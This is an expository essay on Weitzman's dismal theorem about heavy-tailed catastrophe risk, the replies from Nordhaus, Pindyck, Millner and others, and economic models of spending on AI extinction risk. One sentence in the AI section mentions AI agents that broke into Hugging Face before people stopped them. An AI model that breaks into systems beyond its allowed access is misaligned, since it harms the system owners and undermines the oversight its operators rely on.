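| 1,000 | 0.001 | 80 | 0.04 | 0.000005 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 5 million | 45 | 0.00001 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000001 | 1 trillion | 800,000 | 0.004 |

For a fixed λ, more data always reduce the ceiling's contribution to the price. When λ is 1,000, the ceiling dominates the price with four observations and is irrelevant with 20. But a large enough λ can make the contribution arbitrarily large for any fixed amount of data. With 20 observations, the contribution shrinks until λ is somewhat above 10,000, and then grows without limit.

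Mathematicians call this pointwise but non-uniform convergence. For any fixed ceiling, an analyst can collect enough data to make the ceiling unimportant, but no amount of data is enough for every possible ceiling at once. A critic can therefore always propose a lower D and ask whether the conclusion still holds.

The table also shows when the theorem matters little in practice. With 20 independent observations and a λ of 1,000, an analyst could ignore the tail. Weitzman accepts this, and says that conventional analysis works when prior knowledge and data together are large relative to λ. His argument about climate change therefore depends on the judgement that people know very little about the extremes and that λ is very large.

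### Why a finite answer is not enough

Weitzman argued that removing the infinity doesn't solve the problem, because the result is then a large finite number that depends on the chosen limit. This answers the objection that real losses are finite and the infinity is a mathematical accident. He agreed that an economist can remove the infinity by putting a limit on utility, cutting off the distribution or choosing a different prior, and his own D is one of these fixes.

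The four-observation column of the table supports him. Every entry is finite, but the entries range from 3.9 to a trillion, and nothing in the data favours one over another. An analyst can cut off a thin-tailed distribution at some distant point and be confident that the omitted part would have changed the result little, but there is no basis for that confidence when the tail is heavy and the worst case is unknown.

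Computer simulations can hide the problem. With four observations, the chance that consumption falls to about 1% of today's level is 1 in 2,600, so a model that draws 1,000 random futures has a two-in-three chance of missing such a collapse entirely. The results would then look stable but omit a contribution more than twice as large as the entire price when the spread is known. Weitzman recommended that modellers oversample the worst scenarios and include losses of 99% of consumption or more, which no climate model of the time did.

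Weitzman called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" but admitted that he did not know how much extra caution it justified. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing catastrophe. He recommended more research on the extremes and less on refining estimates of the most likely outcomes, along with a search for ways to reduce the tail quickly if it turned out to be too heavy. He also wanted economists to tell policymakers that their estimates depend on where they cut off the distribution.

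### The climate figures

Weitzman's illustration starts from climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew on 22 studies of it. Weitzman weighted the studies equally and found an average probability of about 5% that this warming would exceed 7°C. He estimated from the shape of the distributions' tails that the probability of more than 10°C was about 1%.

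He then added the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release from thawing permafrost and other natural stores. In a simple climate model, the eventual warming depends on a feedback strength g:

warming = 1.2°C / (1 − g)

A warming of 7°C corresponds to a g of about 0.83. One study of ice cores suggested that the extra releases add about 0.067 to g, raising the warming to 11.5°C. The same addition raises a warming of 10°C to 22.6°C, because a small change in g has a large effect when g is close to 1. Weitzman rounded these results to a 5% probability of more than 10°C and a 1% probability of more than 20°C within about two centuries. He called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that their crudeness was part of the point.

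These figures are best read as illustrations from their time. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* of 2021 give a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a narrower range than before. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, cite that range as very likely 2 to 5°C and note that scientists still debate the true value.

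A narrower range does not show that the tail is thin. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the probability of extreme climate sensitivity falls exponentially or as a power law. They add that the theorem is ultimately about consumption, and that there are hardly any data on how economies perform after warming of 7°C or more.

The assumed link between temperature and consumption is crucial to the theorem. Weitzman assumed for simplicity that log consumption falls in proportion to warming. Most climate-economy models of the time instead multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming and γ is a small constant. Weitzman preferred exp(−γT²) at high temperatures. If both formulas give a 2% loss at 2.5°C, their losses are still close at 5°C (7.5% and 7.8%) but differ substantially at 20°C (57% and 73%).

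The choice of formula also affects whether the price is infinite. Under Weitzman's formula, any power-law tail in temperature produces an infinite price. Under the standard one, with an η of 2, the price is infinite only if the tail index of temperature is 4 or less. Conte and Kelly cite estimates of 2 for climate sensitivity, which would make the price infinite under either formula. Nobody has observed an economy at 20°C of warming, so no evidence can show which formula is right.

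### Which catastrophes the theorem might cover

Weitzman thought perhaps half a dozen other dangers might deserve the same treatment. He listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, hypothetical particles called strangelets, and "runaway computer systems". He considered climate change more worrying than any of them, though he conceded this was perhaps little more than intuition.

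His comparisons rest on how much people know about each risk. Astronomers can track asteroids and count past collisions, so they have the equivalent of a large n. He argued that genetically modified crops have the equivalent of a large k, because evolution has already produced countless genetic combinations and few of them could take over an ecosystem. In the case of climate change, people are adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere faster than perhaps ever before in the planet's history, with no record of similar experiments and no firm reason to expect the damage to stop at some level.

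Weitzman did not analyse runaway computer systems any further. By his criteria, a lasting loss of control over AI resembles climate change more than an asteroid, since there is no record of past cases and no agreed limit on the harm. The 22 climate studies have no obvious counterpart for AI. They measured a physical quantity that scientists could define, whereas an analyst studying loss of control would have to choose the variable, its prior and the ceiling with almost no observations.

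## Objections to the dismal theorem and the replies

Few economists dispute Weitzman's mathematics, but critics question whether his assumptions fit climate change and whether a government can base policy on an infinite price for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. One of the main critics was William Nordhaus, who built DICE, a standard climate-economy model. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he agrees that rare disasters can matter enormously but finds no proven case where the theorem applies, in climate change or elsewhere.

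### How far a decision depends on the tail

Nordhaus sorts problems into three classes by how the best decision changes as the analyst includes rarer events. Suppose a planner considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and concludes that nobody should build within 100 metres of a fault. The planner then repeats the analysis with a cut-off of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on.

If the distance hardly changes, the problem has tail irrelevance. If the distance grows but settles, at 300 metres for example, the problem has weak tail dominance, which means that rare earthquakes matter but a best decision exists. If the distance goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, no decision is best. This is strong tail dominance, the case the dismal theorem describes.

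The classes of tail dominance depend only on whether the answer eventually settles. Any calculation with a ceiling on harm does settle, so it has weak tail dominance at most. But it may settle only after including outcomes that nobody has ever observed, which is the practical problem that worried Weitzman most. A critic can therefore disprove strong tail dominance without solving that problem.

### What people would pay to avoid zero consumption

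In Nordhaus's simplest objection, society can spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero if it hit. If η is constant and above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, so society should pay the $10 trillion however unlikely the collision, even at the probabilities as low as 1 in 10 to the power of a million that Nordhaus gives. But real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

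Pindyck (2010) similarly argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that an extra unit of consumption should be worth a great deal to people who have almost nothing, because zero consumption usually means death, but that its value should still be finite.

This objection defeats the infinite price, as Weitzman already conceded by setting a lower limit on consumption, D. With that limit, the asteroid example no longer produces an absurd answer. Suppose that $10 trillion is a tenth of the world's yearly consumption and η is 2. The formula for the share of consumption that people would give up then implies that, when λ is 1,000, they would pay for the deflection only if the chance of a collision exceeded about 1 in 9,000. This threshold is inversely proportional to λ, so it is about 1 in 900 when λ is 100 and 1 in 9 million when λ is a million.

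Weitzman's reply centered on that dependence. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he added that Nordhaus used a utility function with constant η in all his models. If that function is unreliable for extreme losses, Nordhaus's results are fragile too.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called infinity "a side show" and tried a finite estimate instead. If an American earns $50,000 a year and the value of a statistical life is $10 million, a life is worth 200 years of income. Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that very high greenhouse gas concentrations would cause at least 10°C of warming, and treated such warming as the death of humanity. Five per cent of 200 is 10, so each person would pay about ten years' income to eliminate that risk. He admitted that the estimate has serious flaws. It should be lower because the event is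 far in the future, but higher, perhaps considerably, because everyone would die instead of one person.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, prefers a different utility function, in which the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to:

(ν + c/η)^(−η)

Here c is consumption and ν is a positive number that keeps the value finite when c is zero. Risk aversion approaches η at high consumption and falls to zero as consumption does. Millner tested the function on a very heavy-tailed distribution of log consumption. The price of a guaranteed unit of consumption was always finite, but it fell by a factor of about 100 million as ν rose from 0.001 to 1. The price barely changed for ν above 1, and Millner suggests the function with such values as a good alternative to constant risk aversion.

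However, with an η of 4, as in Millner's test, a ν of 1 makes an extra unit of consumption only 2.4 times as valuable to someone with nothing as to someone with today's consumption, and a higher ν lowers the ratio further. Many people would put the ratio far higher, which requires a smaller ν, where the price is again very sensitive. Millner has shown that the infinity comes from a particular utility function, but he acknowledges that choosing a replacement still requires a judgement about how bad catastrophe is.

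### Why a heavy tail is not enough

Nordhaus also gives a simplified model in which a heavy tail produces a finite answer. The probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a heavier tail. Multiplying this density by utility, or by the value of an extra unit, and integrating down to zero gives two conditions:

expected utility is finite only if 2 + k − η > 0

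expected marginal utility is finite only if 1 + k − η > 0

Expected marginal utility, the average value of an extra unit of consumption, determines Weitzman's price. With an η of 2.5 and a k of 2, both conditions hold. Each tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times less likely than the last but makes an extra unit only about 316 times more valuable, so deeper collapses add less and less to the price. With an η of 3.5 and a k of 1, both conditions fail. Each tenfold fall is then only 100 times less likely than the last but makes an extra unit about 3,200 times more valuable, so deeper collapses add more and more to the price.

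Nordhaus concludes that strong tail dominance requires a very heavy tail or very high risk aversion. This is correct for his model, but there consumption itself has a power-law tail, whereas in the theorem the logarithm of consumption does. A power-law tail in consumption is only an exponential tail in log consumption, which counts as thin. In the earlier example with four observations, a collapse to 0.1% of today's consumption was only about five times less likely than a collapse to 1%. Each further tenfold fall reduces the probability by an even smaller factor, so for any positive η, marginal utility eventually rises faster than the probability falls.

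Nordhaus points out this difference himself and treats it as one more assumption for Weitzman to defend. He doubts that scientists start with almost no information and form their beliefs by sampling, as the theorem assumes. Most knowledge of climate sensitivity came from physical principles. Millner, who is more sympathetic to Weitzman, sees no good reason for consumption growth to have the kind of scale parameter that the proof requires.

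The theorem's argument for a heavy tail is therefore open to doubt. By 2011 Weitzman relied less on it and more on the combined effect of warming, damage, risk aversion and discounting. He agreed that a heavy tail in temperature is not enough by itself, because a mild damage formula can make even extreme warming look negligible. In DICE, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%. If that happened in 200 years, after steady 2% annual growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times.

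### A price without a policy

The theorem puts a price on a guaranteed unit of consumption, but Nordhaus points out that it contains no policies and so no comparison of costs and benefits. A government needs to know how much an action would change the tail. For example, if no defence could stop the largest asteroids, even enormous harm from them would be irrelevant to the choice of a defence.

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, showed that the best amount to spend on protection can be finite even when Weitzman's price is infinite. In Millner's version of the argument, people can set aside an amount a today and be certain of having it in the future. They choose a to maximise:

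U(1 − a) + β × E[U(C + a)]

If people set aside an amount a for the future, future consumption can never fall below a. The first unit set aside may be infinitely valuable, but the next ones are worth less because people already have something to fall back on. For example, if η is 2, people do not discount the future, and future consumption without this saving has a 1% chance of being zero and otherwise equals today's, the best amount to set aside is about 13% of today's consumption. It falls to about 3% if the chance of zero is 1 in 10,000, and to about 0.6% if it is 1 in a million.

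An infinite price therefore does not mean that society should spend everything it has. But this result requires a reserve that will certainly survive the catastrophe, and Millner doubts that one exists for climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that a disaster remains conceivable under many policies.

Millner then replaces the guaranteed reserve with spending that only makes extreme warming less likely. At high temperatures, the probability density of warming T falls like 1/T^g, and consumption falls like 1/T^γ. Expected utility is finite only if:

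g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

DICE uses a γ of 2, and a well-known model of climate sensitivity implies a g of 2. With these values, η has to be below 1.5 for expected utility to be finite. Weitzman's estimate of γ was about 6.7, which lowers the limit to 1.15. If spending can raise g above the threshold, governments should spend at least enough to do so. If g stays below the threshold whatever they spend, expected utility is infinitely negative under every policy, and the theorem applies to policy choices as well as to prices. Millner notes that existing research does not establish how g responds to spending.

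*Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013) adds emissions cuts to the model and assumes that they raise future consumption by the same percentage in every outcome. With an η above 1 and a heavy enough tail, the value of cutting one more tonne again grows without limit. The result differs from that of Horowitz and Lange because a percentage increase does not guarantee a minimum level of consumption. If consumption collapses to almost nothing, 1% more is still almost nothing. As Horowitz and Lange argue, an analyst has to consider an investment's return in each possible future together with the value of consumption in that future.

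Nordhaus is right that no policy recommendation follows from the original theorem. But adding a policy to the model does not automatically remove the infinity. Whether it does depends on what the policy achieves in the worst outcomes, where evidence is scarcest.

### Whether people can learn in time

Some critics, including Nordhaus, reply that governments can watch how the climate responds and change policy if disaster approaches. Weitzman accepted the logic, saying that waiting to learn more would be a sensible part of the best policy if carbon dioxide left the air as quickly as sulphur dioxide does.

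Weitzman replied that the climate system reacts too slowly for a correction in mid-course to be reliable. In 2011 he used published estimates of what would happen if carbon dioxide concentrations peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped for good. The concentration would still be about 650 after a hundred years and 500 after a thousand, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution. He had earlier called reliance on such a correction "an article of faith". He thought reflecting sunlight back into space was a possible exception, but that it had heavy-tailed risks of its own.

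The same slowness also supports the critics' case, because high climate sensitivity takes a long time to have its full effect. Millner gives a simple model in which warming after t years cannot exceed a constant multiple of √t, even if climate sensitivity has no upper limit. Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman, in an abstract on the website Stand-Up Economist, also emphasise the ocean's enormous thermal inertia. Extreme warming would therefore arrive late, leaving more time to learn, but by then the gases that cause it would be very hard to remove. Weitzman admitted that nobody had properly modelled whether learning would come fast enough.

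### Evidence from ice cores and economic disasters

Nordhaus used data to estimate an upper limit on the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica records about 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, a simple statistical fit to this record exaggerates how strongly carbon dioxide causes warming, so Nordhaus treated the result as an upper limit. After adjusting for the stronger warming near the poles, he estimated this limit at 10.8°C and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. A firm limit of this kind rules out strong tail dominance in his framework.

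However, a limit on temperature limits harm only if people can cope with the temperatures below it. Weitzman cites research finding that at 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, heat stress would kill a person after about six hours of exposure. Millner objects that standard damage formulas leave people with some consumption at any temperature, even one hot enough to boil their blood. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected welfare loss infinite again for an η of 1 or more.

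Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman for averaging the extreme percentiles of the 22 studies of climate sensitivity, which overstates the uncertainty if the studies are independent. Suppose one study has 10 measurements of a quantity and another has 10,000, each with a standard deviation of 1. The 95th percentile of the error in the average is about 0.52 for the small study and 0.016 for the large one. The mean of the two is 0.27, but pooling all the measurements gives 0.016. Weitzman conceded the principle but replied that most of the 22 studies used different models and methods, so they were not repeated measurements of the same thing. He added that he would still find the result disturbing if the correction reduced a 5% probability to 2%.

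Nordhaus looked for evidence on consumption itself in national economic disasters. He measured ten-year changes in output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. He then estimated a slope for how fast the probability of a decline falls as the decline gets deeper, where a larger slope means a thinner tail. The slope for all disasters was 4.22. Nordhaus concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply, because even with a slope of 3, η would have to be at least 4.

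That figure appears to be one too high. He measured the slope of the cumulative probability, which is k + 1, so a slope of 3 corresponds to a k of 2. By his own condition, expected marginal utility is then infinite once η reaches 3. The tail was heavier for declines of more than 70%, with a slope of 2.36 and a standard error of 0.75. Pindyck considers an η of 2 or 3 well within the usual range. On these estimates, expected marginal utility is finite at 2 and infinite at 3.

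Nordhaus acknowledges that his overlapping periods make the standard errors too small, and that the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A ruined country can also import food and receive aid, which would be impossible if the whole world were ruined. The data show that ordinary national disasters don't trigger the theorem at moderate levels of risk aversion, but the same data contain very little information about a global collapse.

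### Testing the tail index

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for heavy tails in the models that economists use. They studied the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They treated a tail index below 1, which implies an infinite mean, as equivalent to the theorem.

They ran each of three models 100,000 times with randomly varied assumptions and estimated the tail index from the largest results. They repeated this for several levels of risk aversion and rates of pure time preference, the rate at which people discount future welfare only because it comes later. The table gives the range of their maximum-likelihood estimates.

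| Model | Tail index at 0.1% time preference | Tail index at 3% time preference |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 to 7.9 | 16.0 to 18.6 |
| PAGE | 3.5 to 3.6 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2.1 to 6.6 |

DICE and PAGE do not support the theorem, but FUND does at low discount rates. Anthoff and Tol trace the difference between DICE and FUND to how the models treat damage. DICE multiplies consumption by a fraction, so some consumption always remains. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, so consumption can fall to zero. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its uncertain inputs have fixed upper and lower limits.

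They then examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. They estimated a tail index between 1.1 and 1.2, depending on the weighting, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5. They could neither reject nor confirm the theorem.

Anthoff and Tol sensibly recommend that analysts run the test before using an average to guide policy. It is a valuable check on the models, but it cannot show whether the world has a heavy tail. PAGE's tail is thin partly because its builders limited the inputs, and the published estimates reflect researchers' assumptions. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution of future temperature is correct.

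### Strong action with a thin tail

Pindyck questions whether the shape of the tail matters as much as both sides suppose. He compares two distributions of warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. One is exponential, with a thin tail, and the other is a power law with a tail index of 4/3. He sets η to 2 and assumes that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, a much larger loss than in DICE.

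With the exponential distribution, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times its value today, which already justifies a great deal of spending to limit warming. With the power law, the average is infinite. Pindyck then assumes that the value of an extra unit stops rising at some temperature. The table shows the results of his model with several such ceilings.

| Value stops rising at | Loss of consumption at that point | Average value, thin tail | Average value, heavy tail |
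|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99°C | 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 |

With the lowest ceiling, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for action because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. The chance of at least 3°C of warming is 22% under the exponential distribution and 16% under the power law. So a heavy tail is not necessary to justify strong action, and does not always strengthen the case for it.

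The table also supports Weitzman's argument that the ceiling matters when the tail is heavy. Raising the ceiling above 10°C hardly changes the thin-tailed average, but the heavy-tailed average is almost five times as large with the highest ceiling as with the 10°C one.

Weitzman argued that a policymaker who considers a thin tail and a heavy tail equally plausible should lean towards the heavy one, since its consequences are so much worse. He compared this to a homeowner whose advisers disagree about fire insurance and who should not decide by tossing a coin. In Pindyck's model, this advice is right with a high ceiling, where the average of the two answers is about 38, nearly three times the thin-tailed answer. With a ceiling at 5°C, the argument no longer works because the heavy tail gives the lower answer.

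### Whose welfare the calculation measures

Weitzman's model has one representative person, and Millner regards the choice of a welfare function for a whole society as the deeper problem. He shows that total welfare can be infinitely negative at a positive level of consumption, even if every individual's utility is finite, when people differ in their risk aversion and it has no upper limit. The most risk-averse people then dominate the total despite being a vanishingly small share of the population. Small public budgets for asteroid defence are therefore weak evidence of what a whole society would pay, since the few people who set them probably do not include the most risk-averse. The example assumes a particular way of adding up welfare and the existence of extremely risk-averse people, so it is more a warning about method than a finding about real societies.

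The model also tracks only the average welfare of those alive, even though a collapse of consumption to nearly zero would kill most people. Millner proposes multiplying the population by the difference between its average welfare and a critical level, below which an additional life does not make the world better. A catastrophe then gets less weight as fewer people survive it. If population falls fast enough as consumption collapses, the total stays finite even with a constant η.

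Millner's proposal gives extinction a score of zero, so it has the uncomfortable consequence of ranking extinction above a world in which many people survive with welfare below the critical level. The proposal shows that the theorem depends on an ethical assumption that neither Weitzman nor his critics had discussed, but replacing that assumption opens another dispute.

### What Weitzman conceded

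Weitzman's position changed over these exchanges. In 2009 he thought the infinity was "trying to tell us something important". In his 2013 paper, he called the theorem "an absurd result" and its extreme limit "empirically unbelievable", because no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide. He listed several possible faults in the model, including the utility function, the exact shape of the tail and the use of expected utility for such an extreme problem. He also called Millner's overall assessment of the criticisms fair.

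Weitzman kept the theorem as a warning that heavy tails might dominate the economics of a potential catastrophe, and that analysts should not ignore them merely because they are hard to measure. This position is much closer to Nordhaus's than the original dispute suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found "no universal rule" for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies, and agreed that tail events need careful study. The two still disagreed about how much to trust the standard models in the meantime.

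### Whether the objections hold for loss of control over AI

Both economists mention AI only in passing. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify attention to tails. Weitzman lists runaway computers among the dangers that rival climate change and suggests that each such danger may deserve its own rough estimate, but neither economist attempted one for AI.

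The objection to infinite utility applies fully to AI, because it concerns how people value consumption, not what destroys it. No society should pay $10 trillion to remove an arbitrarily small chance of losing control of AI. Consumption is also a worse measure of harm from AI than of harm from climate change. People might permanently lose any say over their future and still consume as much as they do today, which would count as no loss in Weitzman's model.

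Nordhaus's argument from an outside bound is much weaker for AI. No equivalent of the Vostok ice core limits how long a loss of control could last or how much harm other than deaths it could cause. Researchers also have little to test, whereas Nordhaus had thousands of observations of national economies, and Anthoff and Tol had three established models. A researcher could estimate a tail index from simulations of loss of control, but the result would mostly reflect the distributions the researcher chose. Neither the theorem's critics nor its defenders can therefore show whether the tail is thin or heavy.

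The argument about learning in time is in one respect stronger for AI than for climate change. Developers can halt a training run far faster than anyone can remove carbon dioxide from the air, and people did stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the objection holds only if clear warnings come before people permanently lose control, and if developers act on those warnings. The finite-spending result of Horowitz and Lange has a similar weakness, since it requires a reserve that would survive the catastrophe, and an AI system that people could not stop might reach it too.

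Pindyck's argument requires the least information about the tail. If experts think AI has a substantial chance of causing a very large but limited disaster, that alone can justify expensive precautions, whether or not the tail is heavy.

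## Giving human extinction a finite value

Pindyck's argument for strong action requires some figure for how bad the disaster would be, but little knowledge of the tail. If that figure has a cap, expected harm is finite however heavy the tail is. Weitzman set his cap with the parameter λ, which he could only guess. Economists who study AI have tried to base theirs on what people already pay to avoid ordinary risks of death.

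### From one life to everyone's

American government agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied that figure to AI. A 1% chance of human extinction is a 1% chance of death for each individual, so avoiding it is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger lies in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones reasons, spending 5 to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how much safety the money buys. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

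This argument counts only people alive now, so it avoids the dispute about future generations. But it assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as 8 billion separate deaths. Weitzman proposed a "value of statistical civilization" as his upper limit. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) asks whether that value is the sum of the statistical lives or something more. He thinks a plausible limit is possible but expects it to be somewhat arbitrary.

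The $10 million figure is also specific to the United States. Applied to everyone alive, it makes removing a 1% risk of extinction worth $800 trillion, well above the world's total wealth. Economists usually use lower values for poorer countries because people there can pay less, but then the budget for preventing extinction depends on valuing some lives less than others. The method works best when one rich country is deciding how much to spend on its own citizens' safety.

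### Jones's spending model

To find the best budget, Jones has to assume how much safety money can buy. If a country spends a share s of its GDP every year for T years, the remaining risk of extinction is:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The table gives the main inputs.

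| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that share eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk is realised (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With an η of 2 and the baseline inputs, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who place no value on future generations.

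However, the model's units appear to be inconsistent. The equations include the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, while the reduction in risk is worth only about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. With the full cost included, the best budget is zero at the baseline inputs and would also be zero in most of the simulations.

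Since the error is a factor of about ten, the published budgets are roughly right for risks ten times as large. The 15.8% budget fits a 10% risk of extinction, and the 8.3% budget that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk fits a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts such figures for the next decade can still use the model to defend very large budgets, but the model does not support such budgets if the risk is 1%.

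A simpler test does not depend on the model's assumptions about effectiveness. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Nobody knows whether safety research and regulation could achieve that, but it is a much smaller reduction than the published budgets suggest is needed.

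In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh cited the published average of 8% as evidence that societies spend too little on preventing extinction.

### The discussant's objections

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a conference. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari credits the paper for being bold and transparent but raises objections, several of which would apply to any model of this kind.

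One problem is that COVID-19 is a weak parallel for AI risk. It killed identifiable people, and the cost of limiting it was clear, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what money spent on reducing it would pay for. Lashkari also lists catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure those harms, so a budget based on it leaves out permanent disempowerment, just as a count of deaths does.

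Lashkari also doubts the survey estimates, because framing and overconfidence affect answers about small probabilities, and some critics think the questions assume that AI is an existential danger. These doubts would matter less if a 1% risk were enough to justify the spending. But when all the costs are counted, the case for a large budget depends on risk estimates closer to the survey's.

The most practical objection is that reducing the risk is hard to separate from developing AI. Many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its rollout, and the main drawback of that is the lost benefits, which safety budgets never include.

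### How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

Jones had considered those benefits two years earlier. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can use it for as long as it likes, then stop and keep its higher consumption. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

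δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v is about 6. With a g of 10% and a δ of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, the curvature of utility. If c is 1 today:

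v(c) = 6 + ln c when η = 1

v(c) = 7c − 1 when η = 2

When η is 1, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. When η is 2, consumption needs to grow only 57%, which takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the technology at all for either value of η.

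The difference arises because utility has an upper limit when η is above 1, so people who are already fairly rich have little to gain from becoming vastly richer. In Weitzman's model, an η above 1 allowed losses to grow without limit as consumption fell to zero. Jones avoids this by giving death a utility of zero, which makes the loss from extinction finite, while the upper limit on utility applies to the benefits of AI.

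In a second model, society faces a single, immediate risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking if consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When η is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a slightly larger risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

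These results are only as reliable as the estimate of η. Lashkari points out that studies of how the value of life rises with income imply an η between 0.3 and 0.8. When η is below 1, utility has no upper limit. If η is 0.5, for example, v falls as people get richer, so society in Jones's first model would never stop using the technology, and extinction would eventually become almost certain. Jones finds such conclusions unappealing and notes that most work in economics uses an η above 1. But anyone who rejects a value of η because its conclusion is unattractive is no longer using the model to decide how much risk to accept.

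Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and also find that the tolerable risk of extinction depends heavily on η. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over all important decisions and either drives humanity extinct at once or raises growth to between 5% and 40%. With 10% growth and a discount rate of 1% a year, the largest tolerable risk is 40% when η is 1 and about 6 in a million when η is 2, and they conclude that society would often prefer not to build such AI.

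Jones's limit for an η of 2 and the same growth rate is 4.9%, more than 8,000 times Growiec and Prettner's limit of 6 in a million. Most of the gap comes from how the models define the value of being alive. Jones chose a utility function that matches the observed value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that ratio, someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. With a minimum of $1,000, the tolerable risk rises to about 0.6%. Their lower limit at an η of 2 therefore depends heavily on an implausibly low survival minimum, although 0.6% is still strict.

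### Counting future people

Giving future people more weight changes each of these results, but not always in the same direction. Jones's spending model can include a future generation as large as the present population. In the other two models, the analyst lowers the discount rate, which is the rate at which future welfare loses value. Counting a growing population has the same effect as subtracting its growth rate from the discount rate.

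| Result | Future counts for less | Future counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, best yearly budget as published | 15.8% of GDP | 29.5% of GDP |
| The same with costs counted in full | 0 | about 5% of GDP |
| Jones, tolerable risk for infinite consumption (η = 2) | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| The same if AI also halves the death rate | 30% | 91% |
| Growiec and Prettner, tolerable risk for 10% growth (η = 1) | 13% | 68% |
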